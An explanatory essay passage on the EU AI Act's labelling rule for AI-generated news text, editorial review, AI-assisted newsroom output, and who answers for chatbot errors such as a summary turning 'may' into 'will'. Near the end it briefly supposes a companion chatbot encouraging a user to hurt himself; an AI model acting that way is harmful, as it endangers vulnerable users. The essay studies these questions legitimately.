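By human review the Commission means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text. The reviewer must at least check its facts. By editorial control it means control "exercised in practice" by a responsible editor or similar body with the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on grounds of substance, which again includes checking facts and sources. Several things that a newsroom might call review don't qualify:

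- correcting spelling and grammar
- having an editorial policy
- having software review the text
- approving the text without really engaging with it

In an example from the Commission, one AI system writes articles, another edits them and a person then checks only the grammar. The publisher would have to label these articles.

The exemption no longer applies if AI changes the substance of a text after the editor has approved it. For example, if a tool rewrites an approved article for other sites, the exemption covers the new versions only if someone reviews them too.

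A label must be clear to readers by the time they first see the text, so a sentence in the website's terms of use isn't enough. A voluntary code of practice, *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), offers a free icon with the letters "AI". In user tests, versions that spelled out words such as "modified" were clearer than the letters alone.

The code requires less proof than the guidelines do. Media companies that already follow editorial standards and answer to a regulator or press council may rely on their existing procedures. Other publishers that sign the code must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe how they review texts, but they needn't record each review. This avoids much paperwork and keeps officials from monitoring editors' work. But a regulator who doubts that anyone checked a particular article may find no record showing whether someone did.

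The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so a local paper with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

#### The library summary, step by step

Suppose that the newspaper in the library story is in an EU country and publishes the summary today.

1. **Who is the deployer?** The newspaper is. The European Commission doesn't treat employees who act under a company's instructions as separate deployers, so the colleague who prompted the model owes no label of her own.
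2. **Did AI generate or manipulate the text?** Yes. When it discusses the separate duty of AI providers to mark their systems' output, the Commission counts correcting grammar as standard editing but treats a summary as a change of meaning.
3. **Did the newspaper publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest?** It put the summary on its home page, where anyone could read it, and it concerned a public service and a council vote. One of the Commission's own examples is an AI summary of a human-written newspaper article about a town council's decision.
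4. **Did anyone review it?** The colleague posted the result as it came. Had she read it through and fixed a comma, that would have been a formal check and still not a review.
5. **Does anyone hold editorial responsibility?** The publishing company does, since it bears legal responsibility for what appears on its site. It should also make its contact details easy to find.

The newspaper meets the condition about responsibility but not the one about review, so the law requires it to label the summary.

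Now suppose the colleague does compare the summary with the article, notices that "will" should be "may", corrects it, and posts the summary without a label. This seems to satisfy Article 50(4). She might also have to telephone the council, because the Commission requires a reviewer to check the accuracy of the content but doesn't say against what. If the paper has already checked the article, comparing the two should be enough. If the article is itself a rewritten press release, the comparison shows that the summary matches the article, but not that either is accurate.

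Finally, suppose that after she corrects the summary, the website's software shortens it for mobile phones, and the shorter version again says that the council will close the library. AI has changed the substance after approval, so the exemption no longer applies to that version, even though a careful person approved the previous one.

The newspaper could also have complied with Article 50(4) by leaving the original summary alone and putting an "AI generated" icon beside it, but it would still have told the town something false. That limit is deliberate. The *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* says that a label is meant to inform readers of a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Other rules, such as press codes and defamation law, deal with false statements. A label also might not have led the resident to attend the meeting. The warnings that Williams-Ceci and her co-authors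 tested didn't help, although reading a labelled news item is a different situation, and readers might be warier there.

#### When the publisher doesn't know

A publisher can follow the rule only if it knows which of its texts involve AI. Ars Technica didn't know that its article contained AI-made quotations, so it couldn't have labelled them. If the rule had applied then, a regulator might have argued that the exemption failed because nobody had checked the quotations. On that reading, the site would have had to disclose AI use in a passage it believed to be Shambaugh's.

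It can also be hard to tell who the deployer is when an outside contributor uses AI. According to the European Commission, a company remains the deployer when freelancers use AI on its behalf and under its control, but those who only distribute what others have made are not deployers. Hausmann used AI before he submitted his column, in breach of the Financial Times's rules, so the newspaper could plausibly say that he, not the newspaper, was the deployer. But the exemption would probably have covered both of them if the newspaper's editors had checked the column's facts.

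The exemption in Article 50(4) would have covered Druckenmiller's column on the same terms, however much of it AI wrote. Like Gigot's position, it lets a publisher say nothing about AI if somebody takes responsibility for the text. But it also requires someone to check the text, which an author who sincerely agrees with a column may not have done.

### Two meanings of editorial responsibility

European law defines editorial responsibility in two ways. Under the European Commission's interpretation of the AI Act, the person or company with editorial responsibility must bear the ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. The European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 regulation that protects the independence of news media, defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of publications or programmes, whether or not anyone would be liable under national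 law.

A newspaper usually has both legal responsibility for its articles and control over them, but a company whose website publishes AI-written articles automatically can have the responsibility without the control. The company is legally responsible for every article, so it could satisfy the AI Act's condition about editorial responsibility even if nobody there chose or read anything. The Media Freedom Act's definition would also require that setting up the software amounted to effective control over what it published. If the company only told the software to write about whatever was popular that day, it could well have lacked that control.

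The Media Freedom Act's definition also has a weakness. An editor can select twelve stories for the home page and decide their order without opening the summaries underneath. She would control the selection and organisation but miss the word "will". Only the AI Act's separate review requirement obliges anyone to read the sentence and check it.

The Commission recommends interpreting the AI Act's term "editorial responsibility" in line with media law but as a distinct concept, because it also has to cover bodies that are not media companies, such as a weather service that posts storm warnings. For a newsroom, the term is probably best read to mean that the company is legally responsible and that an identifiable person had real power over the text. Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, shows what happens without such a person. Tobitt reports that it used to publish many AI-generated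 articles under the names of reporters who didn't exist. The company has since admitted that this was wrong and now credits much of its work to editorial teams, but Futurism found personal essays credited to those teams. Although a team can be responsible for an article about interest rates, it is hard to see how it could have had the experiences in a personal essay.

### Fifty-two articles in a day

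All these rules depend on an editor who has time to read. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that on 8 October 2026 the business site Quartz published at least 52 articles under one name, Cris Tolomia. They covered dog breeds, energy, drug research, shares and cybersecurity, and Waugh estimates the total at around 20,000 words a day. Most of Quartz's web articles are rewrites of other sources, and Tolomia appears to rely heavily on AI.

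An average article would be about 385 words long. If one person handled them all in eight hours, each would get a little over nine minutes for choosing the story, prompting the model, reading the result and posting it. Reading is not the obstacle, since a person who reads 240 words a minute could get through all of them in under an hour and a half. Checking facts takes longer. Suppose that each article contains ten claims worth checking and that each claim takes two minutes (invented figures). The checks would then take

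52 × 10 × 2 = 1,040 minutes

or more than 17 hours for one day's articles. If the reviewer only compared each article with the text it was rewritten from, at five minutes each, she would need about four hours and twenty minutes. That is possible, but she would then depend on the original publisher having checked its facts, and she would miss any error that both texts share.

These sums don't prove that nobody checks Quartz's articles, since other people may review them and three full-time checkers could manage the longer job. The variety of subjects makes checking harder, though, because the Commission expects a reviewer to have relevant knowledge, and few people can judge both drug research and the stock market. Tolomia has no biography or email address on the site, but that alone wouldn't breach the guidelines, which concern the contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility,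 not each writer.

A high output can still leave time for review. Futurism's *Wall Street Journal Editor-in-Chief Instructs Staff to Welcome AI Sloplords* criticises Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at Fortune, for producing 600 AI-assisted stories in six months, in part by pasting press releases into a chatbot. Over about 130 working days, that is between four and five stories a day, with more than an hour and a half for each. He would have had time to telephone someone about most of them, so whether he did depended on how he worked. A lone reporter producing 52 stories a day couldn't have done so, however conscientious.

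How a publisher uses the time AI saves can affect how well its stories are checked. Chris Quinn, editor of the Plain Dealer, argues that reporters gain an extra working day each week when they no longer have to write. The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* reports that his newsroom has shrunk from some 400 people in the late 1990s to 71. The paper's stories could be better supported than they would be without AI if reporters spend the extra day on interviews and checking, but there will be less time to review each story if they spend it producing more of them. According to Press Gazette, the Independent's chief executive says that editors who use its AI tools are now six times more economically productive. That figure measures money, so these editors may not be handling six times as many articles, but an editor who did so in the same hours would have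 a sixth of the time for each.

Editors do more than check facts. Press Gazette also reports that Reach, a British publisher of local papers, gave a 35-page planning document to its drafting tool. On page 33 the tool found a plan to demolish a café, which a busy reporter might easily have missed, and wrote a ten-paragraph first draft. The woman who runs the café found out after a Reach title published the news on its Facebook page. A reviewer could have checked every sentence against the document without asking whether anyone had called her before publication.

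A publisher that can't review everything it produces can label the articles under Article 50(4) or produce fewer of them. If it does neither and claims the exemption, the person who set the pace is more responsible than whoever had nine minutes to approve each text. The law partly reflects this by making the company, not its employees, responsible for the label.

Since editorial control has to exist in practice, one could test a claim of control by checking how often the editor rejects or corrects a draft. Suppose 2% of a site's AI drafts contain a serious error, or about twenty in a thousand. An editor who approved all thousand unchanged would have the authority to stop those errors but evidently wasn't finding them. A publisher could settle the question by keeping the drafts alongside the published versions, which costs almost nothing, although neither the guidelines nor the code requires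 it.

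## Who answers when no editor stands between the model and the reader?

A news site that publishes 52 articles a day under one name has somebody who could have read them first. Suppose that instead of opening the newspaper's website, the resident asks a chatbot whether the library is closing, and it answers that the council will close it in March, with a link to the reporter's article. Nobody read that answer before she did. The same is true when a search engine puts an AI summary above its results, or when a phone condenses a newspaper's alert into one line and displays it under the paper's name.

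If a neighbour had told her the library was closing, she could go back to him and complain, because he had asserted it. To assert something is to put it forward as true, and people are normally answerable for what they assert. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone asserts what a chatbot produces, so they also disagree about who is to blame for it.

### Did anyone assert it?

#### Nobody did

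Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain some common objections to the idea that chatbots make assertions by imagining ants that happen to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants aren't telling anyone about Chad, because they don't understand the words or intend to say anything. Many philosophers think chatbots don't either. On Paul Grice's influential account, a speaker must also intend her hearer to believe something, partly because the hearer recognises that intention. To meet this condition, a chatbot would have to keep track of what its user thinks.

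Butlin and Viebahn (2025) rely on a different objection in *AI assertion*. They think an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and must be open to sanction by others when it gets things wrong. A model that has only been pre-trained fails the first requirement. A model trained further to give correct answers may meet it, but they argue that it fails the second.

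As Williams and Bayne explain, this second requirement has three parts. Other people must keep track of the asserter's credibility, the asserter must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Users can learn how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings arguably makes a model sensitive to their judgements. But a chatbot has no interests that a bad reputation could damage. Butlin and Viebahn compare it to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but nobody would think the presses had punished it.

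If nobody asserted that the library will close, nobody lied to the resident or spoke carelessly. She can still complain about the product. A company that sells a faulty thermometer hasn't asserted that a particular child has a fever, but the child's parents can blame the company for the false reading.

She can't get much satisfaction from the chatbot itself. If it apologises, the same doubt arises as with MJ Rathbun's apology. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz see reasons to think that chatbots can't make a real one.

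The absence of a speaker also affects what she should believe. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that if machines can't be held responsible, this affects when their outputs can serve as reasons for belief. The neighbour's word gives her a reason partly because he will have to answer for it if he is wrong. If the chatbot can't answer for its errors in a comparable way, she has to treat what it tells her more like an instrument reading and trust it only as far as its record of accuracy justifies.

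#### The company did, by proxy

When a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour, she does the talking, but the request is his and he is responsible for it. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, proposed treating machines in a similar way. A machine can be the original source of a message, which he calls a "speech actant", while law or convention assigns responsibility for the message to someone else. He also allowed that nobody might be responsible.

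In one of his examples, a navigation system is supposed to give the fastest route, but a coffee retailer pays the engineers to make it send drivers past the retailer's shops. The directions are insincere even though the machine has no thoughts to hide, and it is easy to see who is being insincere. A search company that tuned its summaries to favour its advertisers would likewise be deceiving its users, even if no employee wrote a false sentence.

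Nickel considered the summarising programs of the time media, like a telephone, rather than speech actants, because they mostly selected whole sentences from a source and tidied them up. That description doesn't fit a model that changes an article's "may" to "will", because the false claim wasn't in the article. So the newspaper isn't the author of the chatbot's error, even if its name appears beside it.

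It is harder to show that the company is speaking through a proxy. The father knew what he wanted his daughter to ask for, but nobody at the company wanted to tell the resident anything about her library. Williams and Bayne think the idea of a proxy better fits a case described by Green and Michel, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever it issues. Air Canada's chatbot was similar because it answered questions on the airline's behalf about the airline's own fares. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, and its maker endorses few of the answers in advance.

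Butlin and Viebahn raise a further objection, which Williams and Bayne also report. Some proxies only read out a script, while others, like a press spokesman, have some freedom in what to say. The spokesman makes his own assertions about what his employer thinks, so he needs all the abilities that sceptics deny to chatbots. A chatbot has far too much freedom to be a script-reader, but if it were like the spokesman, it would need those same abilities, which was the original problem.

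This is a good objection to the claim that the company asserts the sentence, but the company could be responsible without having asserted it, just as a delivery firm may have to pay for a crash caused by one of its drivers.

#### A gap between the company and the chatbot

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr thinks that holding the company responsible still leaves something out. When a man tells a woman that the bank is open on Sundays, he is responsible to her, but not normally to strangers, for whether that is true. If it is false, he owes her an apology or an excuse.

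Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that learns from each owner. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, her complaint is against Amazon, and Alexa is only a proxy. But if Alexa wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible, because the device isn't defective and has to make mistakes to learn. The owner seems to be owed an apology that neither Amazon nor Alexa can properly give. Löhr concludes that either such machines don't really speak or we should broaden our idea of responsibility to include them, and he prefers the second option.

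His argument is most persuasive when little is at stake. If the mistake were about the dose of a medicine, "it is still learning" would sound like an admission that Amazon had sold the device too early. Matthias's argument about the lifts has the same weakness.

Löhr's account also focuses on the two parties to a conversation. Suppose the chatbot falsely tells the resident that a named councillor took money from a developer who wants the library's land. The councillor took no part in the conversation, but she suffers most of the harm. She needs the accusation to stop. Broadening our idea of responsibility to include the chatbot wouldn't stop it, but the company can at least try to.

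#### The system did, in a thin sense

Williams and Bayne think chatbots come close enough to making assertions that we shouldn't dismiss the idea that they do. Developers train chatbots to be informative. Users worry about false statements in an answer but not in a short story, which suggests they distinguish what a chatbot presents as fact from what it makes up on request. Chatbots can also defend a claim when a user challenges it, and withdraw it when she shows it is wrong.

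Williams and Bayne compare chatbots with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She seems to be doing something like telling people where she went, although she may only partly understand the word and has little idea of what her listener knows. They call this "proto-assertion", meaning that the speaker has only some of an asserter's features, or has them only to a limited degree. They place chatbots in the same broad category, but with a different mix of abilities. For instance, a chatbot may grasp the norms of assertion better than a toddler does.

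The comparison suggests that we should correct a proto-asserter without blaming it. If parents let a toddler answer the phone at a medical helpline, any blame for her answers would belong to them. Similarly, a company that offers a proto-asserter as a news source is responsible for giving it a job that requires more than proto-assertion.

#### Readers pretend that somebody did

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but that users treat it as meaningful in a game of make-believe. The text is a prop, like a doll that children imagine to be a baby. Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, took it as a sign of delusion when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she was using the program. Mallory thinks she may have been no more deluded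 than someone who cries at a play.

People can use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine Italy as a boot, but she learns where Crotone is. Mallory thinks we learn from chatbots, and even from pocket calculators, in a similar way.

This theory doesn't excuse a company's mistakes, though a company might like it because writing a story isn't lying. The resident is playing the game to find out about the library, and the company supplies the prop for that purpose. Similarly, a mapmaker who puts Crotone on the heel of Italy is still responsible for the mistake, even though Italy isn't really a boot.

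The theory also doesn't cover everyone. Mallory accepts that some people aren't pretending, such as those who argue with a bot on social media. Someone who glances at a phone alert under a newspaper's name probably isn't pretending either, since she may not know that software rewrote it.

Fenoglio holds only people answerable for what a model produces, so he avoids choosing among these views. But the resident and the company's staff are all people, and only the resident saw the sentence. How much we can fairly expect of her depends partly on how often such answers are wrong and on whether she could have known that.

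### How often are the answers wrong?

The largest body of evidence comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, which repeated and extended an earlier BBC study. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news. They did this in late May and early June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

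Journalists from the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant the source didn't have). For each criterion, they marked the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
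| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% figure counts answers with any kind of significant issue, so an entirely true answer could be included because it gave no source. Accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations, was a significant problem in 20% of answers, and missing context in 14%. Gemini's sourcing problems also raise the average a good deal.

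Some of the sourcing errors were serious. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical Radio France programme as reporting, altered one of them, and linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of this. This gave the reader a false impression of both the event and Radio France's reporting.

The results also varied by subject. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had significant issues, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants had particular difficulty with stories that were still changing. An upcoming council vote is a small example of such a story.

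The journalists in the study were judging how commercial products used their own employers' work, and broadcasters have an interest in the result. They didn't rate answers by human journalists to the same questions, so we can't tell how many significant issues a strict reviewer would find in ordinary news reports. Asking for one broadcaster's material may also have made sourcing harder than in normal use.

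The share of BBC-reviewed answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the broadcaster's first study to 37% in this one, a sign of improvement. If the second figure comes only from the BBC's 30 common questions, it covers at most 120 answers and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. According to DW, the German international broadcaster, almost a fifth of the answers that cited the BBC in the first study introduced factual errors. Companies have replaced the models behind these assistants since mid-2025, so none of the rates describes current products. In its press release, the EBU (2025) called for continuing independent monitoring and said its members were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

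The assistants gave readers little warning of errors, declining to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (about 0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first study. In a separate BBC survey that the EBU cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. In the same survey, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors, so a newspaper can lose readers' trust over text it neither wrote nor saw.

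The resident bears part of the responsibility, because she could have followed the link and read "may" in the article. Her part seems small, since people ask for a summary to avoid reading the article. The company can test thousands of answers before and after release, and given these studies, it can hardly claim not to know that some will be wrong.

### What did the company know?

The councillor whom the chatbot accused of taking money might sue for defamation. In the United States, a private person normally has to prove that the statement was false and damaging, and that the defendant was at least negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable person would have been. Since the Supreme Court decided *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials have had to prove "actual malice". This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was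 true, whether or not they bore the official any ill will.

That test suits newspapers, where a lawyer can ask about a reporter's notes and any doubts an editor had. Nobody at the chatbot's company saw the sentence about the councillor, so nobody there had a view on whether it was true. If the law counted only what employees thought about each sentence, a company could protect itself by keeping employees from reading the output.

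A court could conceivably look for the knowledge inside the model. Williams and Bayne describe experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns in two models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true, and the reverse. But a model may have no information about a local councillor's finances, and then there would be no such knowledge to find. Even if there were, the court would still need a reason to count it as the company's. The law attributes employees' knowledge to their companies, but an employee can tell her manager that a story is false.

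#### Judging the company's conduct

A court could instead examine what people at the company did, without deciding whether the chatbot is an agent. It could ask how often the company's own tests had produced invented accusations against real people, and whether the company could have made the chatbot decline such questions or answer only from a source that supported the claim. It could also ask what the company did after someone complained.

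Error rates are more relevant to negligence, which concerns the care that people took, than to actual malice. A company can know that one answer in five has a serious inaccuracy without knowing that the answer about the councillor is one of them.

A complaint can change that. Once the councillor has sent the company evidence that she took no money, somebody there knows about this particular claim and has good reason to think it false. The company has a much weaker excuse if it then does nothing and the chatbot keeps producing the claim.

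Stopping it may be difficult, however. An editor can delete a sentence from a web page, but a model can produce the same accusation again in other words. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people a month ask about the councillor and 30% of the answers repeat the accusation. A filter that catches nine out of ten of those 60 false answers would still miss six a month. A court would have to decide whether the company had taken reasonable care, or whether it should have blocked all questions about her, including fair ones about how she votes.

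Companies also warn users that chatbots make mistakes. A warning may give the resident a reason to check the answer, and it is some evidence that the company took care. But the company warned her, not the councillor, who never agreed to bear the risk. A confidently worded answer next to the warning can also weaken its effect.

#### Adopting the statement

A court can also ask whether the company made the statement its own. A newspaper that prints a rumour is normally answerable for it, even if it accurately attributes the rumour to somebody else. By this reasoning, the court has to decide whether the company presented the text to readers as information, and needn't decide whether a model can assert anything.

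A search company that places a summary in its own box, above the links to other people's pages, comes fairly close to adopting the summary as its own statement. A company whose chatbot writes a short story about a corrupt councillor at a user's request doesn't adopt the story, because neither the company nor the user presents it as fact. Answers to ordinary questions fall between these two cases, but they come closer to the search summary when the company advertises its chatbot as a way to keep up with the news.

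When a phone company's AI rewrites a newspaper's alert, readers will attribute the new version to the newspaper. But the newspaper approved only the alert it sent. The phone company chose to rewrite it and leave the paper's name on the result, so the phone company should answer for the change.

The two approaches work best together, because adoption helps settle whose statement it was but the councillor still has to prove fault where the law requires it.

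#### Is the output speech?

An American company might also argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output as speech. This is awkward to combine with the defence that nobody said anything, because if the company claims that the answers express its own choices about what to tell people, it has come close to adopting them.

It could argue instead that the public has a right to receive information, whatever produced it. That argument doesn't require a speaker, so it is compatible with Butlin and Viebahn's view. It is a good reason to stop a government from banning chatbots that criticise it, but a much weaker reason to protect a false accusation against the councillor, since readers gain nothing from being misinformed about her.

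Output can be harmful without being false. If a companion chatbot encourages a desperate user to hurt himself, his family's complaint is about what the product did to him, not whether its statements were true. A court could miss this if it treated every answer purely as speech, but treating every answer purely as a product could give too little weight to the public's interest in hearing unwelcome facts.

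### A summary that only one person sees

The newspaper in the library story had to label its unchecked summary because it published the text. The chatbot's answer to the resident may contain the same words, but Article 50(4) of the AI Act doesn't apply to it. The European Commission counts a text as published only if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, at the same time or one after another. One example in its guidelines of a text outside the rule is a news summary available only to the user who prompted the chatbot.

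Two other parts of Article 50 do apply. The provider must design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark its output in a form that software can detect. The resident therefore knows, or can find out, that AI wrote the answer. But Article 50(4) also gives publishers a reason to check what they publish, because it exempts reviewed texts. The rules for private answers give companies no similar incentive.

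The distinction makes some sense, since nobody could review every chatbot answer in advance and regulators have good reason to stay out of private conversations. But because it depends on who can see a text, it ignores how many people similar texts mislead. If 500 people read the home page and 10,000 ask a chatbot, which tells 3,000 of them that the library will close (invented numbers again), the rule about published text covers only the 500.

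Search summaries and phone alerts are harder to classify. If a search engine shows the same summary to everyone who types the same question, many unrelated people read it one after another, which sounds like publication. If it writes a new summary for each person, it looks more like a chatbot, though the resident would see no difference. A phone alert may appear on only one screen, but the phone's owner didn't prompt it, so it doesn't quite match the Commission's example either.

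The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce the systemic risks they create. One measure it lists is to mark realistic but false material prominently. As the Commission quotes it, that measure covers images, audio and video, but not text.

Private answers are also harder to correct. Anyone can see a mistake on a newspaper's home page, and the reporter might notice within the hour that "may" has become "will". Only the resident sees the chatbot's answer, unless she shows it to someone or the company examines its records. The councillor may not learn of the accusation against her until a neighbour repeats it, and she cannot find out how many other people have read it.
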